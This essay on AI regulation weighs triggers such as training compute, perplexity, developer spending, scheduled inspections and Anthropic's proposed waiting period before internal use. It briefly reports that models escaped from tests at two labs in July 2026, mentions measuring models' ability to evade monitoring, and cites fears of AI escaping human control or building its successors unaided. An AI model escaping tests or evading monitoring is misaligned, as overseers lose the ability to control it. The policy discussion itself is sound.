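Legislators could skip these proxies and regulate models by what they can do. A good test measures the gains from longer reasoning, better training methods and better scaffolds, provided the testers use large budgets and suitable tools. Deciding which models to test is difficult. Caputo argues that the EU's compute threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine. A company can also lower its model's score, deliberately or not, by testing it badly.

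OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and comes from the loss:

- loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)
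- perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. If a model gave each of these tokens a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, which means it would be as unsure at every step as someone guessing a coin toss.

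OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the company's figures for loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. The last column applies the formula, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
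| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki wants common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. That goes further than a trigger, which would only require someone to examine a model that reached a set threshold.

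Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, which is that algorithmic progress in pre-training doesn't make a perplexity threshold outdated. A better pre-training method lowers the loss even if the FLOP total stays the same. Researchers can also roughly predict the loss before a run and measure it as soon as pre-training ends, months before any release.

### Objections to perplexity

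Comparing losses across companies requires care because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model reads a 1,000-word passage as 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another reads it as 1,700 tokens with an average loss of 0.69. Both have a total loss of about 1,170, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the second appears to be in OpenAI's 0.68–0.70 range. Davidmanheim warns that this would count against Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard. Dividing the total loss by words instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

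Another problem is that each company tests on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI names no outside verifier. An outside body could write a secret test text and run it on every company's models, though it would have to keep replacing the text as parts leaked into training data.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them. First, loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Second, developers can alter the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test. Third, a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

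His first point has strong evidence behind it. These are the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason, are more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws the same lesson from OpenAI's own chart. He finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A perplexity trigger would have picked up very little of that progress, but it would have worked better since then,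 because the loss has fallen steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as those at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading companies, a gain that now takes one year would take about two under a cap. Ivanov isn't sure it would carry over, and treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve. The real effect could be smaller because companies facing a cap would put more effort into post-training and test-time compute.

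The risk of gaming depends on what perplexity is used for. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim answers that most other measures would be easier to game, though he agrees that a limit on pre-training alone isn't enough. A company would have a strong reason to cheat if its perplexity score could block its next model, and a weaker one if the score only triggered testing. Perplexity therefore works better as a trigger for testing than as a limit on development, as long as something else covers post-training. Kaplan would combine it with measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

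### The developer

Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of what it is or does, and covers its work as a whole. A law could select developers by revenue, by spending on AI or by conduct, such as training models near the frontier. California and New York already do part of this with their $500 million revenue test.

This approach handles most of the mechanisms well, because they happen inside the same few companies. A rule about how a developer tests, secures and uses its models still applies when the developer adds reinforcement learning, lets the models reason for longer or updates their weights overnight. Revenue and spending appear in company accounts, and a company usually knows a year ahead whether it will cross the threshold.

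A company-wide total also avoids having to decide which compute belongs to which model. Suppose a developer distils ten models in a row, each trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On a literal reading of the European Commission's annex, the earlier models' training doesn't count towards the last one, so none of the ten reaches 10²⁵, even though the company has used 3 × 10²⁵ in total.

Revenue is the weakest criterion for selecting developers, since a well-funded start-up may train a frontier model before it sells anything. Spending on computation is a better one. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million a year pays for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level would cover every company that trains at that scale. It would miss the ten distilled models, which would take only about $21 million of computation. It would also cover firms that use their chips for advertising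 or film effects, but a regulator could exclude those by asking a few questions.

Wilf-Townsend raises the main objection, which is that continual learning would move control from developers to less expert users. He expects pressure either to examine individual users' versions of a model or to regulate how developers allow their models to change.

How much control the developer keeps depends on where the weights are. If it hosts every customer's version on its own servers, it can still limit what the versions learn, test samples of them and switch them off, so a rule can require it to do all three. If customers keep their versions on their own computers, the developer can do little after delivery. Wilf-Townsend leaves open which arrangement will prevail. Companies sell adapters as a hosted service today, which favours regulating the developer for now, except where it publishes its weights.

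### The calendar

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel proposes that governments wanting safety evaluations should inspect companies every month or quarter. He objects to checks tied to the moment between training and deployment because he expects that moment to stop being distinct. A calendar trigger requires no measurement, and its dates are known years in advance. Like scheduled tests, inspections can also detect any kind of change since the last visit.

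The drawback of scheduled inspections is delay. A model updated every five hours would go through about 430 versions between quarterly inspections. If a dangerous change is equally likely on any day, it would exist for an average of 15 days before a monthly inspection and 45 days before a quarterly one. If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it grows by 19% in a month and 68% in a quarter, so quarterly inspectors would regularly find a noticeably stronger model than at their last visit.

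A company could also prepare for a known inspection date by switching to a more cautious version of its model that week. Surprise visits, or logs of which version ran when, would make that harder. But a schedule doesn't determine whom to inspect, so it has to be combined with another trigger. It is also useless for published weights, because nobody can recall copies that people downloaded before the inspection.

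### Internal use and a waiting period

The last candidate is the moment a company starts using a model for its own work. It comes before release, and it matters most if the work is building the next model. Anthropic's chief executive made it part of a legislative plan on November 30, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, describes what each would involve for companies at or near the frontier:

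- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use
- compulsory tests, run by officials or by outside firms with a licence, that could stop a company from releasing a model or from training one internally
- outside evaluators inside the labs, with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve the next one
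- capability thresholds that stop training or deployment unless safety has kept up

The plan combines several triggers. The developer's position determines who is covered, internal use starts the assessment and the waiting period, and capability determines whether the company may continue.

Amodei thinks AI could soon be able to build its successors without any human intervention or understanding, and that companies shouldn't let it. But companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up their chips, so a law has to draw a line somewhere between the two. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the period substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the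 passage in full.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable, but may still use it for safety and security. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

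To apply the 14-day wait, someone has to decide whether the model is significantly more capable than the last one and when its training ended. The end of training seems easy to identify today, but a model that keeps learning from its users never finishes training, so the 14 days would either never start or start again with each update. A company could also use an unfinished checkpoint before the wait begins. Patel's criticism of release checks therefore also applies to this rule, unless the law starts the wait at some other event, such as the first time a version passes a set capability score.

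It is also hard to separate the permitted work from the rest. A tool that finds bugs in training code makes a run both more secure and faster. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see who uses the model and for what, and could notice a project drifting from one purpose to the other. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute, with outside evaluators checking the figures. Those measures would give regulators a more precise standard than "extensive" internal use, which California leaves undefined.

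### What Amodei's critics say

Critics disagree about whether the plan does too little or too much. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop, assumes AI would escape human control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, and only if there were no progress while each new model was idle. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström's main objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

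The shorter wait, 14 days, does look small compared with recent practice. If Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before its release, as Patel reports, a 14-day wait would have covered about 12% of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered between half and three-quarters. Staff could also keep using the previous model during the wait, so much of AI's help in improving models would continue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety practices, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with that help, The Straits Times reports.

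Others doubt that a company should draft the rules. Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A company in the lead has more to gain from rules that hold everyone to the same pace. That is a reason to let an agency set the thresholds and the length of the wait, though it doesn't make the rules wrong. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

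David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, rejected this kind of regime before the November plan appeared. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he leaves safety to the developers and says fears about AI are "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of official approval. Liability needs no trigger and doesn't go out of date when training methods change. But it applies only after harm has occurred, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. It also gives no one a reason to inspect a lab while a model is helping to build its successor.

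### How the triggers cope with each change

The table assumes that someone enforces each trigger properly. "Learning from use" covers both updates from live traffic and models that change while they work.

| Trigger | Longer reasoning | Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Learning from use | AI that helps build AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Misses it | Counts most of it | Counts it, but the total rises slowly | Misses it |
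| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Allows for a limited amount | Counts most of it | Same as above | Misses it |
| Inference compute | Counts it | Counts it if rollouts and data generation are included | Counts the use, not the learning | Counts it together with all other use |
| Capability tests | Catch it if the budget is large enough | Catch it | Catch it if testers repeat them | Catch the stronger model that results |
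| Perplexity | Misses it | Misses reinforcement learning | Misses most of it | Registers better pre-training only |
| The developer | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it while the developer hosts the model | Covers it |
| The calendar | Catches it late | Catches it late | Catches it late | Catches it late |
| Internal use | Covers it inside the company | Covers it once staff use the model | Misses customers' versions | Covers it directly |

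Triggers based on who the developer is or on a fixed schedule are the least affected by technical change, because they don't depend on how a model works. They are also the least precise. They can't identify which of a company's models is dangerous, so capability tests have to do that.

### Regulate now or wait?

Patel concludes more broadly from continual learning that a safety regime written now would entrench an outdated and possibly counterproductive way of dealing with the threats, because nobody knows what AI will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten. The EU's compute threshold partly supports him. It dates from 2023 and hasn't changed, although even the Commission says it must keep up with technology.

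Waiting for the technology to settle is risky too, because it can cause harm in the meantime. Companies already use unreleased models to do much of their research, and in July 2026 models escaped from tests at two of them. Caputo made a similar case in January 2025, when the shift to reasoning models was just starting to undermine the rules. He thought the risks were real, even though a changing technology is hard to regulate. He also thought a rule must be somewhat specific to be meaningful, though too much detail can backfire.

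Laws also take time to work. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, about three years after the EU chose the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If legislators wait to act until continual learning is common, the first models that learn this way could be in use for years before a regulator can demand information about them.

Patel's argument is strongest against rules that set a technical threshold or a single time for testing. It is much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, admit inspectors or keep records of every version, because none of these depends on the model staying unchanged. A legislature could adopt his own monthly inspections now. It could also put an expiry date on the parts most likely to become outdated, so that a threshold lapses unless someone renews it with current evidence.

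### Keeping compute as a first filter

Training compute is still easier to know in advance and to check from outside than any measure of a model's abilities. Capability scores come later, and perplexity figures depend on the developer's own tests. Very large training runs still tend to produce capable models, though some smaller runs now do too. This is a good reason to keep compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler intended, but not as the only one.

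A second test can cover what the compute threshold misses only if the law applies when either test is met. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that pass the compute threshold and also have more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue test therefore spares small companies but doesn't extend those duties to any developer below the compute threshold.

Suppose a developer came under oversight if it trained any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or spent more than $100 million a year on computation for AI. The rules would then cover all its advanced models. Inspectors would visit every quarter, the developer would report when it began using a new model for its own research, and capability tests would determine which safeguards each model needed.

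A company whose best model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would be covered, even though California's model-by-model duties would not apply to that model. If the company then made the model reason for ten times longer or updated it every night, no threshold would have to change, because inspectors would already be overseeing the company. A lab that trained many smaller models would also be covered if its total spending was high enough. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Microsoft has asked the EU to do, would have less effect than it would today, because the largest companies would still be covered on the basis of their spending.

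The developer with ten distilled models would escape both tests, as would anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. But a regulator could test published models without knowing how much compute or money the developer used. It could download the most popular ones and run a short set of dangerous-capability tests on each with a large token budget. This would cost little compared with the training, which the regulator can't observe.
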